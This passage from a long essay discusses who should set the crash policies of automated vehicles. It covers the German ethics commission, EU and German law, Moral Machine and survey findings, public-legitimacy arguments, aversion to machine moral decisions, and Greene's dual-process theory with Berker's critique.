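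- Rule 8 holds that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the situation, so that nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and bars those who create the risks of travel from sacrificing people who do not.

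The commission's members were uneasy about experts deciding such things. They imagined a car on a mountain road that comes upon children playing. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or to risk killing the children. In an automated car, a programmer would already have made that choice, and even if it were ethically correct, someone else would have decided whether the driver should die. The commission saw a danger that the state would paternalistically prescribe correct behaviour. It asked for a weighing-up "based on democracy and fundamental rights" on the related question of how far safety may restrict freedom.

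### Fewer injuries without offsetting victims

The Moral Machine's makers think rule 9 contradicts itself. In their Behavioral Scientist article, they say it seems to be an attempt to combine two opposing expert opinions in one recommendation, and that it is hard to know how to act on both. If a car may reduce the number of injuries, it seems that it may hit one person to avoid hitting five, which looks exactly like offsetting one victim against others.

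The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving tries to avoid the contradiction by looking at when the choice is made. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, ruling that the state may not use innocent passengers as a mere means of saving others. Those passengers were identifiable, whereas nobody knows who the victims will be when an engineer writes a car's software. The commission compares programming the car to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because it lowers everyone's risk. Programming that minimises casualties could be justified in the same way if it reduced every road user's risk equally.

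That condition is very demanding. Suppose a million people use a city's streets, and half usually walk in groups and half alone. If cars never swerve, 15 people in each half die every year. If cars always hit the smaller group, 3 of those who walk in groups die and 17 of those who walk alone. Total deaths fall from 30 to 20, but a solitary walker's annual risk of death rises from 30 in a million to 34. She has no self-interested reason to agree to the second policy, so it would not be justified under the commission's test. Something similar would be true of cyclists, motorcyclists and anyone else who tends to be alone when a car cannot avoid hitting someone.

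The commission also does not follow its argument to its conclusion. It refuses to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, and regards the killing of a person by an automated vehicle as wrong without exception. Where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many the car can save, the commission considers it reasonable to demand the course that kills the fewest people, but its members could not agree on this and recommended further study. These positions contradict each other less than the critics suggest, since one can distinguish redirecting a threat at a bystander from choosing among people already under threat. But an engineer would still have to guess which kind of case a particular crash was.

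The commission's rules do not settle the brake-failure crash. The number of people at risk is the same either way, and rule 9 forbids choosing by age. The ban on sacrificing people who did not create the risk seems to favour the pedestrians, but the commission also writes that nobody may oblige a car's user to sacrifice his own life for others. After nine months of work, a highly learned panel had not reached a verdict on the kind of case that made people want experts in the first place. Rule 8 suggests that its members would not see this as a failure.

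### Young and old

The commission and the public disagree most clearly about age, which mattered a great deal to the Moral Machine's visitors. For anyone who thinks the public's preferences are discriminatory, this disagreement is the best example of experts correcting them.

The experts were less clearly right about age than about social status. Preferring an executive to a homeless person reflects a judgement that the executive is worth more. Someone who prefers a child to a pensioner may instead think that the child has more years to lose, and the Moral Machine's makers note that some people would allocate scarce medical equipment by life expectancy. Age also differs from sex in that everyone who lives long enough is both young and old. The commission's vaccination argument could therefore support favouring the young, because a person at birth might accept more risk at eighty in return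 for less at eight. But people who are already eighty when the policy begins would only lose by it, and many Germans have historical reasons to fear a state that ranks its citizens by how many years they have left.

Scientific American suggests that most respondents might well agree with the experts after reflection. The Moral Machine data can't confirm this, because visitors clicked on pictures and never had to respond to an argument.

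### The European experts' report of 2020

A second expert body, set up by the European Commission and chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the makers of the Moral Machine, took a more modest view of its own role. Its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, also made 20 recommendations. The group doubted that regulators could specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It proposed judging the car by how it distributes risk over all its driving, and accepting its behaviour in a crash if that behaviour follows from a general effort to improve safety and to make different kinds of road user more equal. The group also called for public deliberation about how to share out the risk.

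This suits the case of the overtaking car and the cyclist better than a list of rules for brake failures does. It also changes the role of experts, who can measure how a fleet spreads risk but cannot use statistics to determine which kind of equality matters. Equal deaths per mile travelled, equal deaths per person and equal improvement on today's figures would each produce a different policy.

Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021) propose another way to use experts in *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles*. They complain that the German code does not explain how to implement it, and argue that groups of experts do better at assessing the importance of harms and benefits. They asked a panel of 19 to rate 13 harms and 8 benefits of driverless cars under several arrangements, and the panel favoured regulated fleets under commercial ownership. The panel's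 agreement is weak evidence that this arrangement is best, because six of the experts who helped draw up the list also wrote the paper, and the panel saw the results of one round of harm ratings before giving the next. The importance of a harm is also partly a moral question, and it is unclear why 19 specialists should settle it.

### Who sets crash policy in law

German legislators eventually put some of the commission's rules into force. The federal government sent parliament an action plan on the report within two months (Bundesregierung, 2017), and in 2021 parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow cars with no driver in approved areas. Section 1e of the act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, including changes up to May 2026). If harm is unavoidable, the system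 must take account of the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weight their lives by personal characteristics.

The section does not list those characteristics. A Library of Congress summary (2021) gives age, sex, and physical and mental constitution as examples, the same ones the commission gave. Parliament left out the harder parts of rule 9.

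| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | German commission, 2017 | German Road Traffic Act, section 1e |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or animals | People, strongly | People | Human life has top priority |
| More lives or fewer | More, strongly | Fewer injuries may be a legitimate aim, but no offsetting | General duty to reduce harm, no rule on numbers |
| Young or old | Young, strongly | No distinction | No weighting by personal characteristics |
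| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians, weakly | No sacrifice of the uninvolved, no duty to sacrifice oneself | No specific rule |
| Lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers | Lawful, moderately | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, goes slightly further. It repeats the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics and adds that a car must not put the protection of people outside it below that of people inside. This rules out software that always puts passengers first, but it does not set how much extra risk passengers must accept to spare a pedestrian.

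Other rules set a general level of safety without specifying how it should be distributed among road users. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a system not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, after consulting road users, businesses and safety groups, and lay it before Parliament. The principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Unless the principles prevent it, a fleet could meet both aims while making the roads safer for passengers and slightly more dangerous for pedestrians.

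In the United States, manufacturers have traditionally certified that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states have controlled where driverless cars may operate. In its 2016 guidance, the federal regulator asked companies to consider the ethics of their software's choices, but it dropped the topic from its 2017 guidance.

### What manufacturers still decide

Within these limits, carmakers write the crash policy. In Germany, the manufacturer assesses the car's risks, shows the Federal Motor Transport Authority how it assessed them, and makes a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements of section 1e. If the technical conditions hold, the authority grants the permit. The law does allow later checks, because the car's keeper must store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, and the authority may collect the data. If someone analyses these records,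 they could show how a fleet distributes risk.

The manufacturer's choices begin before the car plans any manoeuvre. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of camera software that is 60% confident that a patch of the image is street and 40% confident that it is a dog. The usual method picks the more likely answer, street. But suppose that mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for answering "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for answering "dog", so the software should answer "dog".

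The same arithmetic applies to people. If the software gives a 5% chance that a shape is a pedestrian and a 95% chance that it is empty road, it should treat the shape as a pedestrian only if missing one is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising this ratio protects pedestrians but makes the car brake more often when it doesn't need to, which is unpleasant for passengers and may endanger them. A real car also has radar and other sensors, so the ratio alone doesn't determine whether someone lives. But somebody has to choose it, and a company that uses the standard method has in effect set it to 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

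The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, which presents Lütge's account of the German rules, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", though programmers currently decide much of this. Chan and colleagues find no explicit mention of this problem in the German, European or international recommendations they cite. They ask who should apply an ethical system to such choices, listing candidates that include the engineer, the company, a philosopher with a doctorate in ethics, standards bodies, politicians, judges and the public.

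## The case for giving the public a say

People who want the public to have a say in crash policy give three reasons. The first is practical, since driverless cars will save few lives if people find their crash policies unethical and refuse to use them. The second is legitimacy, since knowing best does not obviously give anyone the right to impose a risk of death on others. The third is that experts cannot serve the public's interests without asking people what those interests are. The reason matters because a carmaker could address the practical worry with market research, while the worry about legitimacy might call for a vote.

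### The ethical opt-out

In their chapter on the moral psychology of AI, Bonnefon and colleagues accept that ethicists are better trained than lay people to think about such questions. But they consider it a grave mistake to ignore lay people's views, because people who dislike a machine's ethics can refuse to use it. They call this the ethical opt-out. People opt out of driverless cars by not buying them, and even a perfect crash policy can't save lives if nobody buys the cars. People opt out of organ donation by not registering as donors, and of sentencing algorithms by electing judges who vow not to use them.

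The main evidence comes from six online surveys of people living in the United States. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported them in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) and also based their 2016 paper in Science on them. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median answer on how to program cars was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

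People answered differently when asked about buying. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a member of their family. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of software. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

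This is a social dilemma: each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Governments often solve such problems with laws. However, the 376 people in the fifth survey were on average unwilling to have the law enforce the sacrifice, even to save ten lives. In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a driverless car, and the median was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

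These figures show what people said in 2015 about cars they could not yet buy. The respondents had just read a story in which they, and sometimes their child, died. Few buyers would read such a story before choosing a car. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that attitudes so early in a public debate may not last. People have since started riding in driverless taxis, and most of them presumably do not know the cars' crash policy.

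People may also answer differently as passengers and as citizens. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, gave 430 Czechs one of two versions of the same dilemma. Some imagined sitting in the car, and others voting in a referendum on how all cars should behave. They consider the voter's version less biased and recommend it for public consultations. This assumes that a voter's view is the right one to measure, which is sensible for drafting a law but not for forecasting sales.

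Bonnefon and colleagues take no position on how policymakers should respond to the opt-out. Policymakers could adjust the cars' ethics to suit the public, or they could persuade the public to accept the ethicists' view. Either way, they need to know what people find acceptable. The opt-out therefore gives the public influence without showing that it has any right to that influence. It also gives buyers more influence than pedestrians, who cannot refuse to be in front of a car and can opt out only by campaigning against allowing such cars on the road. In the surveys, buyers preferred a car that would protect them even if that meant killing ten or twenty pedestrians. If carmakers simply avoided whatever put buyers off, people without cars would suffer for it.

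### Knowing better and having authority

The American philosopher David Estlund makes an argument that would hold even if nobody ever opted out. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that knowing better does not give someone the right to rule. To anyone who thinks it does, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but this does not entitle her to lock his fridge. Jason Brennan demands competent decision-makers, but that demand does not explain why competence would give them the right to decide for others.

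Estlund grants that some people know more than others about what governments should do. But he holds that political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and he thinks people could reasonably object to any proposed list of wise rulers. Educated people, for example, may share biases that nobody has yet noticed. A panel on crash policy might include few people who walk because they cannot afford a car, and neither the panel nor its critics could be sure how this affected its view of which risks are fair.

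But someone has to set a crash policy, and Estlund's question is just as hard for a majority to answer. A cyclist who loses a vote can ask what makes the other voters her boss. Estlund thinks the fairness of voting is not a sufficient answer, because tossing a coin is fair too. He argues that democracy is acceptable to people who disagree about who is wise, and that it also tends to make better decisions than chance would. Anyone who relies on him therefore has to address the charge that the public is incompetent, by showing that voters would choose crash policies better than a coin toss would, though not necessarily better than ethicists would.

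A related claim is that anyone who puts other people at risk owes them a justification they can accept. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory on a similar idea, that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. On this view, a government could justify a policy to a cyclist by telling her that it lowers her own risk of death, but it could not expect her to accept that passengers matter more because they paid for the car.

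However, people can accept a justification without being consulted. A committee could publish reasons that every cyclist found convincing without ever speaking to one. Strictly speaking, then, the duty to justify a risk requires good public reasons rather than a vote. The case for consultation is that a committee can easily overlook objections that the people affected would raise at once.

### The algorithmic social contract

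In a 2018 paper on what he calls society in the loop, Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist who helped to make the Moral Machine, tried to set out what public control of software would involve. He starts with a human who supervises an automatic system and corrects its mistakes, as a pilot does with an autopilot. One supervisor is enough if everyone on board wants to reach the same airport, but Rahwan argues that when a system affects groups with conflicting interests, society has to do the supervising. Its members must agree on how to trade one value against another and how to share the benefits and burdens, and they need some way to check that the machines comply. He calls this an algorithmic social contract, which Bonnefon and colleagues define as "an agreement between citizens, mediated by machines".

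The rules for matching kidney donors with patients suggest how a crash policy could be written so that the public can judge it. Bonnefon and colleagues compare the points that two American programmes used before 2016 to decide which patients had priority. One gave 2 points to a patient of 17 and 3 to a patient at the same medical centre as the donor. The other gave 100 points for being 17 and 25 for being at the same centre. People without medical training can see that the programmes gave youth different importance, and can ask why. A published crash policy might similarly state how much extra risk to passengers is acceptable to prevent one pedestrian's death, and inspectors could compare each fleet's behaviour with that figure. Bonnefon and colleagues defend trolley-style dilemmas partly because the dilemmas make such trade-offs visible to people who cannot read software.

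The word "contract" suggests more consent than there would be. Unlike kidney donors, pedestrians do not sign up, and a citizen who voted against a crash policy would still share the road with cars that follow it. Rahwan's idea is a useful list of what a society would have to settle and monitor. But it does not explain why a person who rejected the terms is bound by them, so it still needs an argument like Estlund's.

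### What experts cannot know without asking

The Moral Machine's makers point out in their Behavioral Scientist article that even wise and public-spirited experts have to find out what is good for the public. They propose using large online studies to supplement the opinion polls and public consultations that policymakers already use. The studies would inform policymakers' decisions without dictating them. If experts disagreed, they could use public preferences to break the tie or start a wider debate. If they rejected a popular preference, such as the one for sparing the young, they would at least know that they needed to explain why. A government in Asia could also check whether European guidelines suited its own citizens before copying them.

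This is hard to dispute when it comes to people's own interests. A wheelchair user knows how long she needs to cross a junction, and a cyclist knows how close cars can pass before she gives up cycling. But the Moral Machine asked visitors to judge strangers rather than describe their own interests, and a preference for sparing executives doesn't show what executives or homeless people need from a car. It would be more useful to ask people how much extra risk they would accept as passengers to be safer on foot. Economists can estimate some of this from what people pay for safer cars, but those estimates depend on people's wealth as well as their fear, and they leave out people who never buy a car.

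The modest version also leaves the final decision with the experts, so most supporters of expert committees could accept it. It would disappoint anyone who agrees with Estlund, because a committee that can ignore the public's advice still has to explain what gives it the right to decide.

### Letting each owner choose

The philosopher Jason Millar would give the decision to the person in the car. In an article for Quartz, he imagines a car on a single-lane mountain road that is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the person inside. Millar thinks this problem has no correct answer that designers could apply to every case, so any such rule would be arbitrary. He compares the choice to an end-of-life decision in medicine. A cancer patient decides for herself whether to have chemotherapy, and her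 doctors respect her decision. He argues that designers who choose on a driver's behalf risk "paternalism by design".

The analogy holds only for a driver who would rather die than kill the child. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while a driver who tells her car to stay on course risks the life of a child who had no say in the decision. Respect for autonomy may be a good reason to let people sacrifice themselves when the law does not require it, but it is a poor reason to let them sacrifice others. It is also unclear who would choose in a taxi, or in a car carrying the owner's children.

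In 2017, three Italian legal scholars, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, proposed an "ethical knob" that would let owners set how much weight a car gives its passengers' lives compared with other people's. The settings run from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. Suppose that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has an 80% chance of killing a pedestrian. With equal weights, the car swerves, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. If the owner gives the passenger's life double weight, the expected harm of swerving becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the car stays on course, as it would at any weight above 1.6.

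A knob would at least make it clear who chose. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of a car's software is to blame for the harm it does. An owner who had turned the knob to egoistic could hardly blame the manufacturer. But the European rule against ranking people outside the car below those inside would seem to exclude the egoistic half of the range. A knob that went only from impartial to altruistic would fit both that rule and Millar's comparison with patients.

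### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue in a 2017 paper that the state should impose a single setting, because owners who chose for themselves would end up in a prisoner's dilemma. In an example of the dilemma with invented figures, a million people each own a car, and all of them ride and walk equally often. Ten times a year, a car has to kill either its only passenger or two pedestrians. The table gives one owner's yearly risk of death, in chances per million.

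| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 10 | 30 |
| Her car protects its passenger | 0 | 20 |

An owner is safer in a car that protects her, whatever the others choose. But if everyone chooses this selfish setting, each of them faces a risk of 20 in a million instead of the 10 in a million they could all have had. Even an owner who would like to be considerate has a reason to choose it, because she would otherwise be at greater risk when others are selfish. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting that minimises harm is in everyone's interest.

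The conclusion depends on people being in similar positions. Someone who travels only by car faces no risk from these crashes if all cars protect their passengers, and a risk of 10 in a million if all cars minimise deaths. Requiring cars to minimise deaths may be fairer, but it is not in her interest. Participants in the 2015 surveys who disliked such a law may have missed the dilemma, or they may have pictured themselves only as passengers.

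Gogoll and Müller's argument is stronger than Millar's, because an owner's setting is never a purely personal matter. But the claim that there should be one setting does not imply that officials or ethicists should choose it. Citizens could vote for a mandatory setting, and if owners cannot each choose for themselves, the public can only have a say collectively.

### Aversion to machines that make moral decisions

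Many people seem to dislike machines making moral decisions at all. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies of online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, some participants read about a human who made a life-and-death decision, and others read about a machine that did so. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for that human or machine to decide.

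| Decision | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |

Participants also rated how well each decision-maker could think and plan, which Bigman and Gray call agency, and how much it could feel, which they call experience. Participants saw machines as having some agency and almost no experience. These perceptions statistically accounted for much of the aversion, though in the study of successful surgery only agency made a clear difference.

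The aversion was hard to remove. Giving the medical computer an expressive voice and a claim to have emotions did not significantly raise its rating. When 100 people could choose who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. Competence mattered a great deal when participants could compare it directly. Only 7% chose the computer when it and the doctor both had a success rate of 75%. When the computer's success rate was 95%, 72% chose it, and 28% still preferred the doctor despite knowing that the doctor was more likely to fail.

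These results suggest that the public would not welcome machines that decide by logic alone, but they are much weaker support for a public vote, because neither study asked participants to choose between experts and the public. Participants in the driving study compared a computer with a human driver, and those in the parole study compared a computer with a committee of specialists and community representatives. The driving study also left out the people who write a car's rules, so participants may have rejected a machine that makes up its own morality, which a crash policy doesn't require.

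### Trust in AI moral advisers

More recent research concerns machines that only give advice. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In one, about 1,000 people in Britain read advice on dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding a group in hiding. They trusted an AI less than a human who gave the same advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice. When the analysis allowed for whether they agreed with the advice, they also had less trust in advisers, human or AI, who recommended killing one person for the greater good. In another of the four studies, 48.5% of participants thought the adviser who always recommended such killings was the most likely to be an AI. People could therefore distrust a car that minimises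 deaths both because it is a machine and because it would sometimes kill one person to save more.

But people who distrust an AI may still do what it recommends. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested advice about everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, yet advice changed their minds just as much when they believed it came from an AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. Here they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the person, and also more rational and more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups.

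People seem much less averse to ethical advice from AI once they have read it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took real problems from a New York Times ethics column and compared the columnist's answers with those of GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Among people who had seen only the problems, 72.6% wanted advice from a human expert. Among people who had read both answers, 53.2% preferred the human's when the answers were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Advice on private problems is very different from a binding rule about whom a car may hit, but an aversion that shrinks so much after people read the advice is unlikely to be a settled conviction.

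### Whether aversion shows illegitimacy

People who object to a moral machine may think that it will decide badly, or that it has no right to decide. Evidence of good decisions should answer the first objection but not the second. The fall that Meincke and colleagues found suggests that many people were mainly worried about the quality of the machine's decisions. But Bigman and Gray's participants marked the machine down even when the child recovered. They may have been objecting to its authority, or they may still have doubted its decisions, which would be reasonable because one successful operation might be luck. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, gives the clearest sign of a concern with authority. Its participants often refused to trust a robot adviser's morals even when they agreed with its advice, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness".

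Even so, people's belief that a machine has no right to decide does not make that true. Some people are averse to vaccines, but this does not make a vaccination programme illegitimate. Nor would a carmaker gain authority over pedestrians by running advertisements until everyone felt comfortable. Aversion is an obstacle to adoption whatever causes it, but it bears on legitimacy only if there is a good reason behind it, such as that nobody can hold the machine to account, or that a company wrote its rules without the consent of the people it endangers. A government should answer such reasons, and it can hardly do so by citing the machine's success rate.

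The reason Bigman and Gray's participants seem to have had is awkward for critics of the public, who believe that feeling makes people unfit to judge. In a further study, 485 people read about a colonel who ordered a risky drone strike. They treated a lack of feeling as a defect in a judge, considering it less permissible for the colonel to decide if he had little capacity to feel, as well as if he had little capacity to think.

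## Whether emotion spoils moral judgement or informs it

People who say that emotion makes the public unfit to judge may mean either of two kinds of emotion. Integral emotion is about the matter being judged, such as grief over a child killed by a car. Incidental emotion comes from something unrelated, such as annoyance at a parking fine. Nobody defends incidental emotion as a guide to crash policy, because a parking fine is no reason to give jaywalkers less protection. The serious dispute is about integral emotion, because grief over the child might be a response to a very good reason for a policy.

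### Moods from unrelated sources

Research on disgust, the feeling psychologists have studied most closely here, suggests that stray moods don't easily change people's moral verdicts. This weakens one argument against opinion polls and referendums. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that a bad smell or a filthy desk made at least some people judge moral offences more harshly. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such studies, with 5,102 participants, in a 2015 meta-analysis. On average, disgust made verdicts harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 54% of disgusted people would be harsher than the average person in a neutral state, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The effect disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' preference for striking results.

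Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have a larger effect on moral judgement than other sources of disgust. But in 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which students had judged more harshly after a bitter drink than after a sweet one or water. The eleven research teams in the new study tested 1,137 people and found a difference close to zero.

Other moods may matter more. The philosopher Selim Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, mentions an experiment in which people who had just watched a comedy clip were more willing to push the man off the footbridge than people who had watched a dull documentary. The clip made no comparable difference to the ordinary trolley case. This is a single experiment, but moods probably affect some hard choices. They matter less for a policy that many people discuss over several months, because moods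 vary between people and from week to week. A widely reported crash could affect everyone at once, but the emotion it caused would be integral to the decision.

### Greene's dual-process theory

The most influential account of integral emotion in moral judgement is the dual-process theory of Joshua Greene, an American psychologist who trained as a philosopher. According to Greene, quick emotional responses drive deontological judgements, which forbid certain acts, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, even when they would have a better result. Slower reasoning about harms and benefits drives consequentialist judgements, which favour whichever act has the best overall result, such as pulling the lever in the switch case, and the two processes compete.

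Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, reported two brain-imaging experiments that he and four colleagues ran. In each, nine people lay in a scanner and considered 60 dilemmas, saying whether a proposed action was appropriate. Some of the dilemmas had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The team divided the moral ones into two groups:

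- In "personal" dilemmas, the action would seriously injure particular people and would do more than deflect an existing threat. Examples were the footbridge case, taking one person's organs to save five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat.
- The "impersonal" group contained all the other moral dilemmas, such as the trolley case, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy likely to cause more deaths than its alternatives.

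During personal dilemmas, brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active than during the rest, and some areas linked to working memory were less active. In the second experiment, people who called a personal harm appropriate took longer to answer than those who called it inappropriate (an average of 6.8 seconds against 5.0), as if they first had to overcome an emotional response. Greene and his colleagues called their conclusion descriptive and did not claim to have shown that any judgement was right or wrong.

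The evidence from response times did not hold up. As Berker explains, some of the personal cases were hardly dilemmas. In one, an architect wonders whether to push his unpleasant boss off a building. Almost everyone rejected such ideas at once, which lowered the average response time for "inappropriate". When Greene's team later excluded these cases, they found no reliable difference. The brain scans also fit the theory only partly. In a larger study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues argued that emotion and reasoning both play crucial and sometimes competing roles. But activity in the posterior cingulate, an area associated with emotion, predicted consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas.

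In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, circulated as work in progress, Greene (2010) accepts the point about response times but complains that Berker neglects better evidence from Greene's own later experiments and from other laboratories. In a 2008 experiment, for example, a distracting task slowed people's consequentialist answers to hard personal dilemmas but did not slow their deontological answers. If the task had weakened the process behind consequentialist answers, one might also have expected fewer of them, but they did not become rarer.

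The evidence makes it likely that emotion contributes to the refusal to push, but it does not support a neat division between emotional people who follow rules and unemotional people who count lives. The review chapter *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* lists the rejection of a sharp divide between cognition and emotion among the field's important later developments.

### From how people judge to how they should judge

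Greene and Peter Singer both think the dual-process theory gives us reason to distrust deontological judgements. They offer a debunking argument, meaning one that tries to discredit a belief by explaining what causes people to hold it. In Berker's reconstruction, which Greene considers fair apart from some details of wording, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The emotional responses behind deontological judgements depend on whether a harm is personal.
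2. Whether a harm is personal makes no moral difference.
3. Therefore those emotional responses depend on something that makes no moral difference.
4. Therefore deontological judgements, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no weight.

Singer and Greene add an evolutionary story to explain the first premise. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close quarters, by hitting, strangling or using a stick or stone. Humans therefore evolved a strong reaction to such violence but not to flipping a switch. Singer sees no reason why killing someone by a method available a million years ago should be worse than killing them by one invented in the past two centuries.

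Whether emotion spoils moral judgement or informs it matters for crash policy because the German ethics commission refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several. If that refusal were just a leftover emotional reaction to close-up violence, a rule that minimised deaths would look much better.

Berker first rejects three cruder arguments, which resemble common complaints about the public. One is that emotion is worse than reasoning. This assumes what it needs to prove, since many philosophers think emotions help people discover what matters. Another is that emotions are rough short cuts and therefore unreliable. But nobody can tell that a short cut leads to wrong moral answers without already knowing the right ones. The third is that our emotions evolved for an environment that no longer exists. Evolution also produced our capacities for consequentialist judgement and mathematics,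 so this argument would discredit those too.

Berker's main objection to the better argument is that its moral conclusion depends on the second premise, which neuroscience does not supply. A judgement that depends on something irrelevant is unreliable whether the person making it is upset or calm, so one could delete the word "emotional" from the argument without weakening it. Berker also doubts the first premise. Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, imagined five people sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the turntable round, but it will then crush a bystander. This counts as personal under the 2001 definition, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible.

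Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because consequentialist judgements might have faults of their own. Someone who only counts deaths may be ignoring a relevant fact, such as that the person who dies gains nothing from the others' survival. Philosophers were debating whether such facts matter long before brain scanning existed.

### Greene's reply

Greene agrees that no moral conclusion follows from science alone, but thinks science can still help us reach one. He draws an analogy with research on juries, which might find that a defendant's race affects verdicts in capital cases. To conclude from this that some verdicts are unfair, we also need the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant. But without the research, people might never know that race was having any effect.

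He then offers a better-controlled 2009 experiment as his equivalent of the research on race. In it, separate groups of people judged four versions of the footbridge case.

| How the man falls onto the track | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Someone pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Someone beside him uses a switch to open a trapdoor | 59% |
| Someone farther away uses a switch to open a trapdoor | 63% |

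The same number of people die in all four cases, so anyone who counts only deaths should judge them alike. Yet approval nearly doubles when the killer uses a switch instead of a push. Greene calls the relevant factor personal force, and almost everyone would agree that it makes no moral difference whether the killer uses his muscles or a switch. Greene therefore blames deontological intuition for the inconsistency. He also thinks this is a bigger problem for deontologists than for consequentialists, because deontologists build their theories to fit such intuitions, while consequentialists can ignore them.

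Greene is also suspicious because people often invent reasons for their choices afterwards. His essay *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between identical pairs of tights laid out in a row. They tended to prefer the pairs on the right, but explained their choices by praising the knit or the sheerness. Greene suspects that deontological philosophers similarly justify verdicts they would have reached anyway. A committee that publishes elaborate reasons for its crash policy could do the same.

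Greene is right that experiments can contribute to a moral argument by revealing that an irrelevant factor affects people's verdicts. But his own analogy supports Berker's point about emotion. A racist juror can be calm, and his verdict is still discredited because it depends on race. Similarly, anyone who wants to dismiss the public's view of crash policy has to identify an irrelevant factor that affects it, not just point out that people have feelings about the subject.

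Personal force cannot be that factor, because nobody pushes anyone when software steers a car into a pedestrian, whichever policy the software follows. The bias that Greene has best established therefore gives no reason to distrust people's answers about cars. Also, 37% of those asked about the distant switch did not accept using it, so an aversion to pushing cannot be the only reason people object to sacrificing the man. They may object to using him as a means of saving others. Greene says that this objection also reflects a quirk in how the brain represents actions, but he leaves the argument for a later book.

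### Automatic settings and new problems

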